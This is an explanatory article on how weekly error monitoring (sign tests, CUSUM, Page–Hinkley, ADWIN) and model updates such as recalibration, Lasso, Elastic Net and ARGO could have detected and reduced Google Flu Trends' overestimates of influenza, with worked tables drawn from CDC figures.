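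The same check helps separate changes in the data from changes in people's habits, such as a move from search engines to AI chatbots. Someone who describes a fever to a chatbot adds nothing to Google's counts, and someone who reads an AI answer at the top of the results page may not need to search again. Either habit would lower the query fraction for a given amount of illness, so a model fitted to earlier years would underestimate flu. The size of any such effect would have to be measured. The extra zeros of 2024 are not evidence for it, because they appeared in the figures for years that predate such chatbots.

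## Which monitoring would have caught it

A spreadsheet with one row per week would probably have revealed GFT's overestimation a year before the press reported it. Each row needed only GFT's estimate, CDC's figure for the same week, the error of a naive baseline and a running total of GFT's errors, all of which were public or easy to calculate. Google already compared GFT with CDC's figures after each season. Monitoring would have required making that comparison every Friday, when CDC published, and deciding in advance how much error to accept.

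### Keeping the record

The operator first stores every estimate as issued, with its date and model version, and never overwrites it. Google overwrote the original model's public estimates in September 2009, which hid the model's error that spring.

CDC's figures need the same care because CDC revises them. Kandula and Shaman could compare GFT with CDC's first figures only because an archive of those figures had recently become available. The archive begins with the 2009–10 season and covers the nation and its ten regions. CDC did not publish first figures for individual states in those years, so nobody can repeat the comparison at the state level.

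The next step is to match each estimate with the official figure for the same week, keeping both the first and latest versions of the official figure. CDC first reported 5.6% for Christmas week 2012. The figure rose to 6.0% a week later, according to Contemporary OB/GYN, and eventually to 6.07%. GFT's estimate for that week was 41% too high compared with the first figure and 30% too high compared with the last.

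Each row also needs the error of a naive baseline that uses only figures the operator had at the time. When a week ended on Saturday, the newest official figure was the one CDC had published the day before, for the previous week. Using that figure as the estimate for the week just ended would have given errors of 0.95, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08 percentage points for the four weeks from 30 December 2012. GFT's errors for those weeks were about 4 to 6 points. The baseline's 0.95-point error came when ILI fell after Christmas.

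A slightly less naive baseline predicts this week's ILI from the figure two weeks ago, using a straight line fitted to past data. Lazer and colleagues used this kind of baseline as their simplest comparison for the 2013 GFT model. GFT did better than the baseline over the model's first thirty weeks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The last entry is GFT's own error, which should have a sign and be proportional to the truth. The logarithm of the ratio does both:

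e = ln(estimate / official figure)

The error e is 0.69 when the estimate is twice the official figure and −0.69 when it is half, so errors in opposite directions can cancel when added. For small errors, e is close to the percentage error, so 0.05 means about 5% too high. In weeks with very little flu, such as in summer, the ratio exaggerates small absolute errors, so an operator can leave those weeks out or also record the error in percentage points.

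### Counting overestimates

The simplest test ignores the size of the errors and counts how many are too high. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and the weeks are independent, the probability of k or more overestimates in n weeks is

P = [C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + … + C(n,n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k weeks out of n. This is the sign test.

GFT was too high in all but eight of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. Even if all eight exceptions fell in the first year, it was too high in at least 44 of the first 52 weeks. The probability of that by chance is about one in five million. CDC's figure for the 52nd week was due in late August 2012, so a sign test on those 52 weeks would have clearly shown the upward bias before the severe season began.

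A run rule is quicker to apply. For example, the operator might investigate whenever eight weekly errors in a row have the same sign. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, such a run would occur by chance once every 255 weeks on average, or about every five years.

Both tests will also flag a model that is always 1% too high, which nobody would want to replace. To find errors that matter, a test has to account for their size.

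### Adding up the errors

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up errors until they amount to something. To detect overestimates, the operator updates one number each week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the error the operator tolerates each week. Errors below k reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of them can't hide a later fault. A second sum, with −eₜ in place of eₜ, detects underestimates.

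*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page on quality control. Hinkley developed the method further in 1971. The allowance, k, is usually set to half of the smallest shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. An allowance of 0.10 therefore suits a shift of 0.20 on the natural-log scale, which means estimates about 22% too high.

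With that allowance and a threshold of 1.0, the five weeks around the 2012–13 peak give the following sums. Both settings are illustrative.

| Week starting | CDC's first figure due | Log ratio e | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 4 January | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30 December 2012 | 11 January | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 6 January 2013 | 18 January | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
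| 13 January 2013 | 25 January | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.18 |
| 20 January 2013 | 1 February | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.88 |

The sum passes 1.0 in the week of 6 January. CDC published its first figure for that week, 4.6%, on Friday 18 January, as Drug Store News (2013) reported that day. The log ratios in the table use CDC's later figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures CDC first published, the sums for the first three weeks are 0.24, 0.84 and 1.53, so the alarm would still have come on 18 January.

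That is a week after Winstein pointed out the gap. CUSUM has no advantage over a person comparing the two curves when the error is as large as January's, but it is better at catching smaller errors that persist, like those of the previous winter.

In the first week of 2012, GFT's estimate was 64% too high, which would have added 0.40 to the sum. Three such weeks would have set off the alarm. From October 2011 to May 2012, GFT's average error was 28% of the official figure, and nearly all of its errors were overestimates. An overestimate of 28% adds about 0.15 a week, so at that rate the sum would have passed 1.0 in about seven weeks. The exact date depends on how the errors were spread over the season, but the alarm would very probably have gone off that winter, a year before the failure that made the news.

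Machine-learning software usually offers a version called the Page–Hinkley test. *NOMAD* (2025), a paper on choosing between models for data streams, defines it with a running sum m and the lowest value M that the sum has reached:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), summed over i from 1 to t

Mₜ = min(m₁, …, mₜ)

Here x is the monitored quantity, x̄ᵢ is its average up to observation i, and δ is the allowance. The alarm goes off when mₜ − Mₜ exceeds a threshold λ. Franck and colleagues note that this form is equivalent to CUSUM if both measure errors from the same fixed target.

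However, the running average makes a large difference. If the test starts when a model is already 25% too high and the model stays that way, every error equals the running average, so the Page–Hinkley sum never rises. A CUSUM with a target of zero and an allowance of 0.10 passes 1.0 in the ninth week. On the five weeks in the table, a Page–Hinkley test with the same allowance reaches only 0.38, because the average rises with the errors. A longer history of good weeks would keep the average lower. But the operator of a nowcast already knows what the error should be, either zero or the small bias the model had in good years, and has no reason to estimate it from data that may include the fault.

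Default software settings can be just as unsuitable. In CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, the Page–Hinkley threshold is 50 and the allowance is 0.005. Even with a fixed target of zero, a log ratio of 0.85 would have to last 60 weeks to exceed that threshold. Such defaults suit streams with thousands of observations rather than a series with one figure a week.

### Adaptive windows

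CUSUM needs a target, and some operators have none. For example, an operator may not know a fraud detector's normal error rate and may only want to know whether it has changed. The operator could compare the last month with the month before, but a short window gives noisy averages and a long one reacts slowly. ADWIN, the method Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) present in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, chooses the window length from the data.

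ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each new error, it tries splits of the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a certain amount, it drops older observations and reports a change. In the version with the simplest guarantee, that amount is

ε = √[ ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ]

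where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the averages more precise, and shrinks after a change, so that old data stop influencing the result.

With 10,000 predictions in each part and δ = 0.05, ADWIN can detect a change of about 4 percentage points in an error rate, but it is far too slow on weekly data. If log ratios from −1 to 1 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a year of perfect estimates comes before the five weeks in the table, the required difference is 0.96, almost the whole scale, while the actual difference is 0.34. An error as large as the one in mid-January would have to last about 48 weeks to trigger an alarm. ADWIN needs so much data because its formula has to hold for any distribution of errors. CUSUM needs only three weeks because the operator supplies the target and has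 some idea of how much the errors normally vary.

### Why false alarms multiply

If GFT's errors are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM settings used above give one false alarm in about 930 weeks, or 18 years. This rate assumes a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 in the log ratio, which corresponds to GFT's average error in 2010–11 of 15% of the official figure. The allowance is then half a standard deviation and the threshold is five, a common combination in quality control.

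Lazer and colleagues found that one week's GFT error helped to predict the next, which makes long runs of errors with the same sign much more common. If each error has an 80% chance of having the same sign as the one before, a rule that raises an alarm after eight in a row gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks, compared with every 255 weeks if the errors were independent. CUSUM also gives more false alarms. If half of each week's error carries over into the next, the variance of the errors' sum over a long period is three times what it would be with independent errors.

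Prati and de Faria measured false alarms on simulated streams without drift. With the default threshold, between 8% and 68% of runs raised at least one false alarm, depending on how quickly the detector discounted old data. Each run involved hundreds of checks or more, and because successive checks shared most of their data, the nominal threshold did not control the error rate for the whole run.

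One remedy is to average the errors in blocks before testing them. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on predicting interference in wireless networks, reports that a Page–Hinkley test on individual samples raised about ten times too many alarms. The researchers therefore ran the test on averages of 100 samples and chose the threshold from 20 recordings without drift. GFT had only about 30 weeks of data per flu season, so monthly averages would have removed some of the dependence between errors but delayed every alarm.

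Filtering out all autocorrelation does not solve the problem, because drift itself produces autocorrelation. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) proves that any stream with concept drift has dependence over time, and notes that even an instantaneous change can affect the errors for many observations. When Prati and de Faria set thresholds on shuffled electricity-market data, one of their detectors raised a false alarm in 99% of runs once they restored the original order. A correction for autocorrelation reduced that to between 22% and 25%, but it also reduced the share of deliberately introduced faults that the detector found, from over 90% to between 9% and 29%. The data also contained real drift, which the experiment could not separate from the introduced faults.

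GFT's errors tended to be largest near the peak of the flu season, and holidays change both searching and doctor visits. An operator can account for this by subtracting the model's usual error for that part of the season from each new error before adding it to the sum. With only a few seasons of data, it is safer to estimate the usual error for broad periods, such as autumn, the holidays and late winter, than for each week.

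Revisions to the official figures can also cause false alarms. In its report for the week ending 12 January 2013, CDC warned that earlier figures were likely to change because some clinics were reporting late due to the holidays and the amount of flu. If the threshold in the worked example had been 0.8, the first figures would have set off the alarm on 11 January with a sum of 0.84, but the final figures give a sum of only 0.68 for that week. GFT was wrong, but a similar revision could push an accurate model over a low threshold. The operator should recalculate the whole sum from the latest figures every Friday, and can wait a week if the sum is only just above the threshold. In the region that includes California and Arizona, CDC's revisions were about as large as GFT's errors, so an alarm based on first figures might have reflected late reports as much as a fault in GFT.

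Monitoring more series produces more false alarms. GFT covered the nation, ten regions and fifty states. If each of those 61 series gave one false alarm in 930 weeks, the operator would get one about every 15 weeks, and considerably more often if the errors were autocorrelated. People who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing will eventually stop looking. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), a comparison on synthetic and real data, concluded that the detectors it tested were not fully reliable as alarms. Detectors based on prediction errors raised false alarms when drift was very gradual.

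### Setting the threshold from good years

The threshold should come from the model's live errors, kept in their original order, in years when it worked. For the 2009 GFT model, those years were 2009–10 and 2010–11. The calculation should exclude the following winter because GFT's error had already grown sharply relative to a naive baseline's, although Google was satisfied with the model at the time. Including that winter would have raised the threshold by treating the faulty errors as normal. The calculation should also exclude the weeks Google used to fit the model, since errors on training data are usually smaller than live errors and would make the threshold too low.

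The operator runs the CUSUM over each good season and sets the threshold above the highest value it reaches in any of them. Two seasons are not many. The ten regional series add data, but less than ten times as much, because the regions move together. The operator can also cut the good seasons into blocks of about six weeks and build a thousand artificial seasons by drawing a block at random for each part of the winter. This keeps neighbouring errors together and in their proper time of year. The operator then picks the threshold that the CUSUM exceeds in only 5% of the artificial seasons.

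Prati and de Faria took a similar approach with simulated streams, choosing thresholds that gave an alarm in 5% of 200 runs without drift, then checking them on 200 other runs. The right threshold depended on the length of the run. For one detector it was 12.0 for 1,000 observations and 20.8 for 3,000, while the textbook value was 11.83 regardless of length. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless it is stated for a specific period, such as one flu season.

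Models that output probabilities, such as a patient's risk of dying in surgery, allow another approach. Franck and colleagues add up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better each outcome fits a specified fault than it fits the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk of death and the operator wants to know if the true odds are twice the model's odds. Doubling the odds raises the risk to 33%. If the patient dies, the sum rises by ln(0.333/0.2), or 0.51, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.18. To set the alarm threshold at each step, the researchers simulate thousands of outcomes, assuming the model is right, and see how high the sum gets by chance.

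In simulations with a false-alarm rate of one in 200 per step, the method's first alarm came after 205 to 234 steps on average when the predictions were right. When the true odds were double the predicted ones, it came after 37 steps with one prediction per step and 20 steps with three.

This way of setting thresholds would not have worked for GFT, because limits based only on chance would have been far too narrow. Nearly 2,000 clinics and practices reported each week, so the national ILI percentage varied very little by chance, while GFT was often off by 10% or more even when it was working well.

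A more cautious threshold of 2.0, instead of 1.0, delays the alarm in the worked example by one week, to 25 January 2013. At the average rate of error in 2011–12, the sum would have passed 2.0 in about 14 weeks, still within that winter. When a fault is likely to last for months, a few weeks' delay is worth accepting for alarms that people take seriously.

### Monitoring the inputs instead

Every test described so far requires the true labels. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that methods for adapting to drift generally assume that labels arrive immediately, which is rarely true in production. *DT-GOL* (2026), which proposes a method for learning with delayed labels, uses the term "blind adaptation zone" for the period after the relation between inputs and labels has changed but before the first labels reflecting the change arrive. Error-based detectors fail if that period is long.

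GFT's label delay was about a week, while the drift went on for two years. The delay could have held up an alarm by a week or two, but it can't explain why nobody acted on the errors of 2011–12.

Some operators can't wait for the true labels. For classifiers, Prati and de Faria propose an interim measure that counts each unlabelled case according to the model's own probabilities. They show that the bias depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, so the estimate is least reliable when calibration has drifted. Using the same idea for GFT would have meant treating its latest estimate as correct until the CDC's report on Friday.

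The operator can instead monitor the inputs, which needs no labels, by comparing recent ones with those from a reference period and investigating if they differ too much. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed such a method at American Express for very large datasets whose true labels are not immediately available. They describe controlling false positives in that setting as extremely challenging. In the 2022 comparison, detectors based on the data's distribution did worse overall than those based on errors, and produced many false positives on data with categorical variables.

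GFT's spike detectors monitored inputs. Such a monitor can show that searches have surged, but without the CDC's figures it can't distinguish an epidemic from a scare. In December 2012, there was both an epidemic and heavy news coverage of it.

Monitoring the mix of queries would have raised a false alarm during the 2009 pandemic, when the mix changed a great deal but the revised model still tracked ILI well. This kind of monitoring has some appeal because worried people and sick people search for somewhat different things.

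Input monitoring can also miss a fault completely. If a smaller share of sick people see a doctor, for example, the searches don't change.

Monitoring the inputs is useful mainly because it is fast and detects broken data. If a logging error removes a tenth of all searches, the operator can find out within hours instead of waiting for Friday's official figures. The inputs also help the operator interpret an alarm triggered by the model's errors. When searches surge and the errors stay small, the model is tracking an epidemic. If the estimates become too high during a surge, news or a change to the search engine is a likely cause. If the errors grow while searches look ordinary, the operator should check the official figures for changes such as a new definition of ILI or a different set of reporting clinics.

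### Someone to act on the alarm

An alarm is useful only if a particular person has to respond to it by a set date. Lazer and colleagues could not even find someone at Google to tell about faults in the published data. The person responsible also needs the authority to act before anyone knows the cause. For GFT, that could have meant putting a warning on the website or showing the CDC's latest figure next to the estimate.

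To find the cause, an operator can start with the questions that Franck and colleagues suggest. Did someone change the model without recalibrating it? Do current conditions, such as the season, differ from those in the training data? Have new kinds of cases appeared? In January 2013, Google would also have had to ask what had changed in its search engine and in the news. Franck and colleagues say an operator can simply recalibrate on recent data, but they expect better results from consulting people who know the subject.

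The response to a detected change may matter more than the choice of detector. In the wireless study, replacing the researchers' own detector with a Page–Hinkley test increased the average delay in finding one of the changes from 462 samples to 572. But the two detectors led to nearly the same results when the system kept its older data and sorted them into new bins. There is less research on what to do after detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that drift research offers sound ways to detect a change but does not address whether the remaining evidence is good enough for the decisions that depend on the model.

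The operator should also record each alarm. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as true if it comes within a set time after a drift begins, as repeated if it follows a true alarm within that time, and otherwise as false. Repeated alarms are normal with CUSUM because operators usually reset the sum to zero after each one. In the worked example, a sum reset after 18 January passes 1.0 again on 1 February. The second alarm shows that nobody has fixed the original fault.

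## Which updates would have reduced the error

After the 2012–13 season, Google ran several alternative models on the five weeks around the peak. In the week of 13 January, the official figure was 4.52% and GFT's live estimate was 10.56%. Refitting the same model to data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21%, which removed about 39% of the overestimate. Two models that gave each query its own coefficient did better. Lasso gave 6.88%, removing 61% of the overestimate, and Elastic Net gave 5.82%, removing 78%.

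| Week starting | CDC, % | Live GFT, % | Refitted, % | Lasso, % | Elastic Net, % | BSTS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 6.74 | 5.26 | 4.18 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 5.38 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 6.88 | 5.82 | 6.27 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 6.35 | 5.39 | 6.27 |
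| Average absolute error, points | | 4.56 | 2.41 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 1.67 |

The averages are calculated from the weekly figures that Copeland and colleagues published. BSTS presumably stands for Bayesian structural time series, a method that combines a trend and a seasonal pattern with a selection of predictors.

Refitting reduced the error about as much as simply scaling down the estimates would have. In the winter of 2011–12, GFT's error averaged 28% of the official figure and was nearly always an overestimate. Dividing 10.56% by 1.28 gives 8.25%, almost the same as the refitted model's 8.21%. The closeness is partly luck, but Google could have calculated that correction in the summer of 2012. Copeland and colleagues write that more data would not settle how to deal with "truly anomalous years".

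Google also writes that the new regression models "slightly overpredict" flu in 2012–13. This understates the error, since even Elastic Net was 43% too high in the week of 6 January. It also missed the peak, with an estimate 0.8 points too low in Christmas week. Its average error over the last four weeks of the table was 1.21 points, whereas repeating CDC's latest published figure would have given an average error of 0.29 points. Google ran this test after the failure, on five weeks it already knew to be bad, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do in another winter.

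### Why separate coefficients help

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. When there are more queries than weeks of data, many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and most of them predict badly. The Lasso and Elastic Net avoid this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. They minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − μ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢₜ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ| + η Σᵢ βᵢ²

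where yₜ is the outcome in week t, xᵢₜ is the volume of query i, βᵢ is that query's coefficient and μ is a constant. The Lasso uses only the first penalty, so η is zero. Elastic Net uses both.

The first penalty increases at the same rate however small the coefficient is. If a query improves the fit too little to offset this penalty, its coefficient becomes exactly zero. The second penalty is almost zero for very small coefficients, so on its own it shrinks coefficients but doesn't remove any queries.

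The Lasso and Elastic Net also divide coefficients among similar queries differently. Suppose two queries have tracked flu identically and need a combined coefficient of 1. The Lasso's penalty is the same whether one query gets all of it or each gets half. Elastic Net adds a squared penalty, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second (0.5² + 0.5²), so it splits the coefficient evenly. If news coverage then doubles the volume of one query, the pair's contribution to the estimate rises by half under Elastic Net. Under the Lasso, it may double or stay the same, depending on which query the method kept.

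Spreading the weight across many queries protects an estimate against a surge in one of them, but not against a surge in all of them. This may be why Elastic Net removed most of the error in January 2013 but still left the estimates too high.

Google also proposed reducing the influence of certain queries when a separate measure showed heavy news coverage of flu. Copeland and colleagues give no results for this method. It could hide a real epidemic, as could a spike detector that looks for longer surges.

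### Recalibrating with late labels

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and correct its output with the CDC figures as they arrive. The simplest method is to divide each GFT estimate by the ratio of the GFT estimate to the CDC figure two weeks earlier.

| Week starting | Live GFT, % | Ratio two weeks earlier | Recalibrated, % | CDC, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2013 | 10.11 | 1.30 | 7.77 | 4.33 |
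| 13 January 2013 | 10.56 | 1.85 | 5.70 | 4.52 |
| 20 January 2013 | 9.41 | 2.33 | 4.03 | 4.22 |

The average error over these three weeks falls from 5.67 points to 1.60, close to Elastic Net's 1.45 for the same weeks. Most of the remaining error is in the first week, when the latest available ratio came from before the jump. Using the figures CDC had published at the time gives slightly better results (7.17%, 5.27% and 4.28%), but only because the first figures for the two holiday weeks were too low, which made the ratios larger.

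Dividing GFT's estimate by its ratio to CDC's figure from two weeks ago is the same as multiplying that CDC figure by GFT's growth since then. Recalibration therefore discards GFT's level but keeps its direction. Between the weeks of 23 December and 6 January, GFT's estimate rose by 28% while CDC's figure fell by 29%, and no correction of this kind could have fixed the wrong direction before CDC's figures came in.

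Fresher labels reduce the error a great deal. In the middle of the week, before CDC's Friday report, the latest available ratio was two weeks old. By Saturday the previous week's ratio was available, and using it gives estimates of 5.45%, 4.52% and 4.03%, with an average error of 0.44 points. Repeating CDC's last figure would still have been more accurate in those three weeks, because flu-like illness was hardly changing.

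Recalibration can also cause errors when a disturbance ends. If worried people had stopped searching at the end of January and GFT had immediately given a correct estimate of 4%, dividing by 2.33 would have lowered it to 1.7%. The correction would have stayed wrong until the new labels arrived.

Recalibration also requires labels for the places the model covers. In 2013, an operator could have recalibrated GFT's national and regional estimates against CDC data, but CDC did not yet publish percentages for individual states. To recalibrate the state estimates, which had much larger errors, the operator would have had to use the region's ratio.

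### Combining GFT with the official figures

Dividing GFT's estimates by a ratio assumes that their growth is right. A regression can instead use past weeks to estimate how much weight to give GFT and the CDC figures. One such regression combined GFT's estimates, its recent errors, the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. Up to 2013, its mean absolute error was 0.232 points, less than half of GFT's and about 25% below that of a model using only the CDC figures and time of year. Search data were therefore still useful, even though GFT's estimates were far too high.

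Kandula and Shaman corrected GFT with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past weeks into groups with similar inputs and predicts the average outcome of the group that the current week falls into. The inputs were the official figures for the previous three weeks and GFT's estimates for the current week and the three before it. They fitted a separate forest for each region and for the nation, using all the data since October 2009 that would have been available at the time.

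In 2012–13 the correction reduced GFT's mean squared error from 5.753 to 0.617, a reduction of 89%, though the paper's abstract gives 80%. In the other four seasons the reduction was 44%. The method limits overestimation because it averages past outcomes, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. The national random forest could not have produced 10.6% in January 2013, since the official figure had never been above 7.7%. For the same reason, it would underestimate an epidemic larger than any in its training data.

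In 2012–13, a forecast from the official figures alone was more accurate than even the corrected GFT. Its mean squared error was 0.431, about 30% lower. In the other seasons the corrected GFT was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.215 against 0.301 for the official figures alone.

In Kandula and Shaman's tables, CDC's first figures had a smaller error than the corrected GFT estimates in every season except 2011–12, when the two were nearly equal. The tables therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the corrected estimates were more accurate. The advantage of the corrected estimates was that they were available six days sooner.

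Those days are more useful in forecasts of later weeks. Adding the corrected GFT to forecasts one to four weeks ahead reduced the mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.605. The error fell in every season, though the improvement in 2012–13 was not statistically significant. In two of the ten regions, the forecasts got worse.

### Re-weighting the queries every week

Correcting GFT's output doesn't show which queries caused the error. Santillana and colleagues refitted their model every week with a separate coefficient for each of its 100 queries, so it could at least shift weight between them. They left unrelated queries in the list, and the Lasso kept the coefficient for one of these, about the St. Louis Cardinals' spring training, near zero almost the whole time.

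In 2012–13, this model's root mean square error was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for GFT, and its estimates were closer to the official figures every week. GFT's estimates had a slightly higher correlation with the official figures (0.927 against 0.919), so an operator who chose by correlation would have kept GFT despite its larger errors. From the end of 2009 to September 2012, when GFT's errors were smaller, this model would have reduced the error from 0.3 points to 0.2.

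Santillana and colleagues stress that the model corrected its overestimate of the peak two weeks later, whereas GFT had needed a manual revision. But flu-like illness peaked at Christmas that winter, so the correction came after the peak had passed.

ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), the model that Yang and colleagues published in 2015, uses past official figures as well as individual queries:

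yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼyₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢXᵢₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the ILI percentage in week t, and Xᵢₜ is the logarithm of the search volume for query i. The first sum runs over the previous 52 weeks, so the model can use both last week's level and the level at the same time last year. The second sum runs over 100 queries. ARGO re-estimates all the coefficients each week from the latest 104 weeks, using the Lasso penalty. On average it keeps only 14 of the 100 queries, because last week's official figure already contains much of the information in the searches.

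Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with GFT, their own version of the weekly re-weighting method, and two autoregressions. One autoregression used the official figures for the last three weeks, and the other also used GFT's estimate. The table gives each method's root mean square error divided by that of the naive baseline, which repeats last week's official figure. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the baseline.

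| Season | GFT | Last three official figures | The same plus GFT | Weekly re-weighting | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 2.03 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

ARGO is the only method that beat the baseline in every season. In 2012–13 its error was 0.34 points, against 0.50 for the baseline and 2.22 for GFT.

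The table also shows that in 2012–13, when GFT was failing, the autoregression on the official figures did worse with GFT added than without it, and both versions did worse than the naive baseline. The weight on GFT had been fitted to two earlier years, and GFT retained some of that weight as its estimates went wrong. A few very large misses account for most of the combined model's poor result, since its mean absolute error was only 2% above the baseline's.

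In another test, which used the figures CDC first published, adding GFT to an autoregression raised the error in 2012–13 from 0.30 to 0.45. Adding a count of tweets from people who reported having flu lowered it to 0.21. Internet data could therefore improve the estimates that winter, as long as the method separated people who were ill from people who were just talking about flu.

These results seem to conflict with the combination that cut the error by 25%. The most likely reason is that the combination used CDC figures at least two weeks old, while Yang and colleagues assumed that last week's figure was available. A nowcast from searches adds less when official figures arrive sooner. Over the whole period they studied, adding GFT to the autoregression reduced the mean absolute error by only 4%.

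It is harder to say how much of ARGO's success comes from search data. Over the whole period, its mean squared error was less than half that of the autoregression on three official figures. But ARGO also used 52 weeks of official figures, and the published comparison doesn't include a version of ARGO without search data.

### The missed peak

Every search-based method in the comparison missed the 2012–13 peak, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an unprecedented surge in searches. By their count, ARGO's peak came one week late, the weekly re-weighting method's two weeks late and GFT's about four weeks late. ARGO recovered fastest because it could shift weight from the queries to the official figures as well as between queries.

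This limit applies to any method that learns from labels, because in the first week of a surge the operator has only old evidence about what the searches mean. The published repairs shortened the period of large errors from months to weeks, which would have greatly improved GFT's record, but the estimates would still have misled a health official reading them in early January.

All these tests were also retrospective. The researchers knew when GFT had failed, and they designed their methods to address faults that others had found in it. As a precaution, Yang and colleagues chose ARGO's type of penalty using data from before April 2009, and its queries using only data available at the start of each test period. But they ran the tests on search volumes downloaded years later, which may differ from what Google's tools would have shown at the time.

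ARGO also depended on Google Trends for its search data and Google Correlate for its list of queries. When Yang and colleagues downloaded the same queries from Trends on 25 days in April 2015, the model's error varied little. Its root mean square error for the 2014–15 season averaged 0.226 points, with a standard deviation of 0.013. But Google closed Correlate in 2019, so anyone who wants to refresh the list now has to choose queries another way.

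The closest evidence to a live test comes from Kandula and Shaman, who briefly report that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two seasons with unusually large and long outbreaks. They give no figures for those seasons.

### How much history to use

Every method that learns from recent weeks needs a rule for how many weeks of data to use. Using more weeks makes the corrections less noisy, but the method adapts more slowly, so its corrections may be out of date.

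Suppose an operator corrects each estimate by the average log ratio of the last w weeks, with labels that are one week old. If the weekly errors vary randomly with standard deviation σ, and the bias grows by d each week, the expected squared error of the correction is

σ²/w + d²(w + 1)²/4

The first term is noise, which falls as the window gets longer. The second comes from using old data, since the average label in the window is (w + 1)/2 weeks old. With σ at 0.2, as assumed for GFT in good years, the best window is six weeks if the bias grows by about 2% a week and 14 weeks if it grows by 0.5% a week. After Christmas 2012 the log ratio rose by about 0.3 a week, and at that rate the best window is only the latest week. No fixed window suits all three cases. GFT's errors were autocorrelated, so averaging would have removed less noise than the formula implies.

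More complicated models need longer training windows. ARGO estimates 153 coefficients from 104 weeks of data, which works only because the penalty sets most of them to zero. Yang and colleagues found that two years of data were too few to tune separate penalties reliably, so they used one penalty for both the queries and the official figures. In their trials on data from 2007 to 2009, Elastic Net was no better than the Lasso, although it had been better in Google's five weeks. Two years also contain only two flu seasons, so one unusual winter makes up half of the seasons used to fit the model.

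Two versions of the weekly re-weighting method give a rough idea of how much these choices affect the error. Santillana and colleagues fitted the method to data going back to 2004, used official figures that were two weeks old and kept the queries chosen in 2009. Their error for 2012–13 was 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues ran it with a two-year window, official figures that were one week old and queries chosen in 2010, and the error was 0.54 points. The versions differed in all three choices, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

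A correction fitted to a window of past data can also reflect the errors of a model that has since been replaced. In 2014–15 GFT alone beat the naive baseline by 30%, but the autoregression that included GFT beat the baseline by only 9%. When that season began, the two-year window still covered two older versions of GFT and the winter of 2012–13, when GFT's estimates were very inaccurate. The regression had probably reduced the weight it gave GFT just before Google replaced GFT's model with a better one. An operator who replaces a model should therefore restart the correction too, or run the new model on past weeks to provide data for fitting it.

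### Which official figures to learn from

The official figures change after publication, so a test has to specify which version a method could use. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the figures available in each week, but still judged every method against the final ones. ARGO's error in 2012–13 was 0.31 points, slightly lower than in their first comparison.

For the simpler models, whether adding GFT helps can depend on which version of the official figures is used. In 2011–12, adding GFT to the autoregression raised the error from 0.17 points to 0.23 with final figures as inputs, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.18 with the figures available at the time. The first official figures were less useful for prediction that winter, so the search data could add more information. In 2012–13, adding GFT increased the error with either version.

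Testing on final figures makes official data look more useful than they are in live use. The same problem can arise in training. Kandula and Shaman used first figures for the current season but final ones for earlier seasons, so their models learned from inputs that were more reliable than the ones they would receive. It would be more consistent to store every version of the figures and train on the inputs available each week, with the final figure as the target.

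All the successful repairs use official figures as an input, which has two drawbacks. They can't work in a country without flu surveillance, where a nowcast from searches would be most valuable. They also give health officials a less independent check on ILINet than the original GFT did, because a model that starts from last week's ILINet figure will tend to repeat ILINet's errors.

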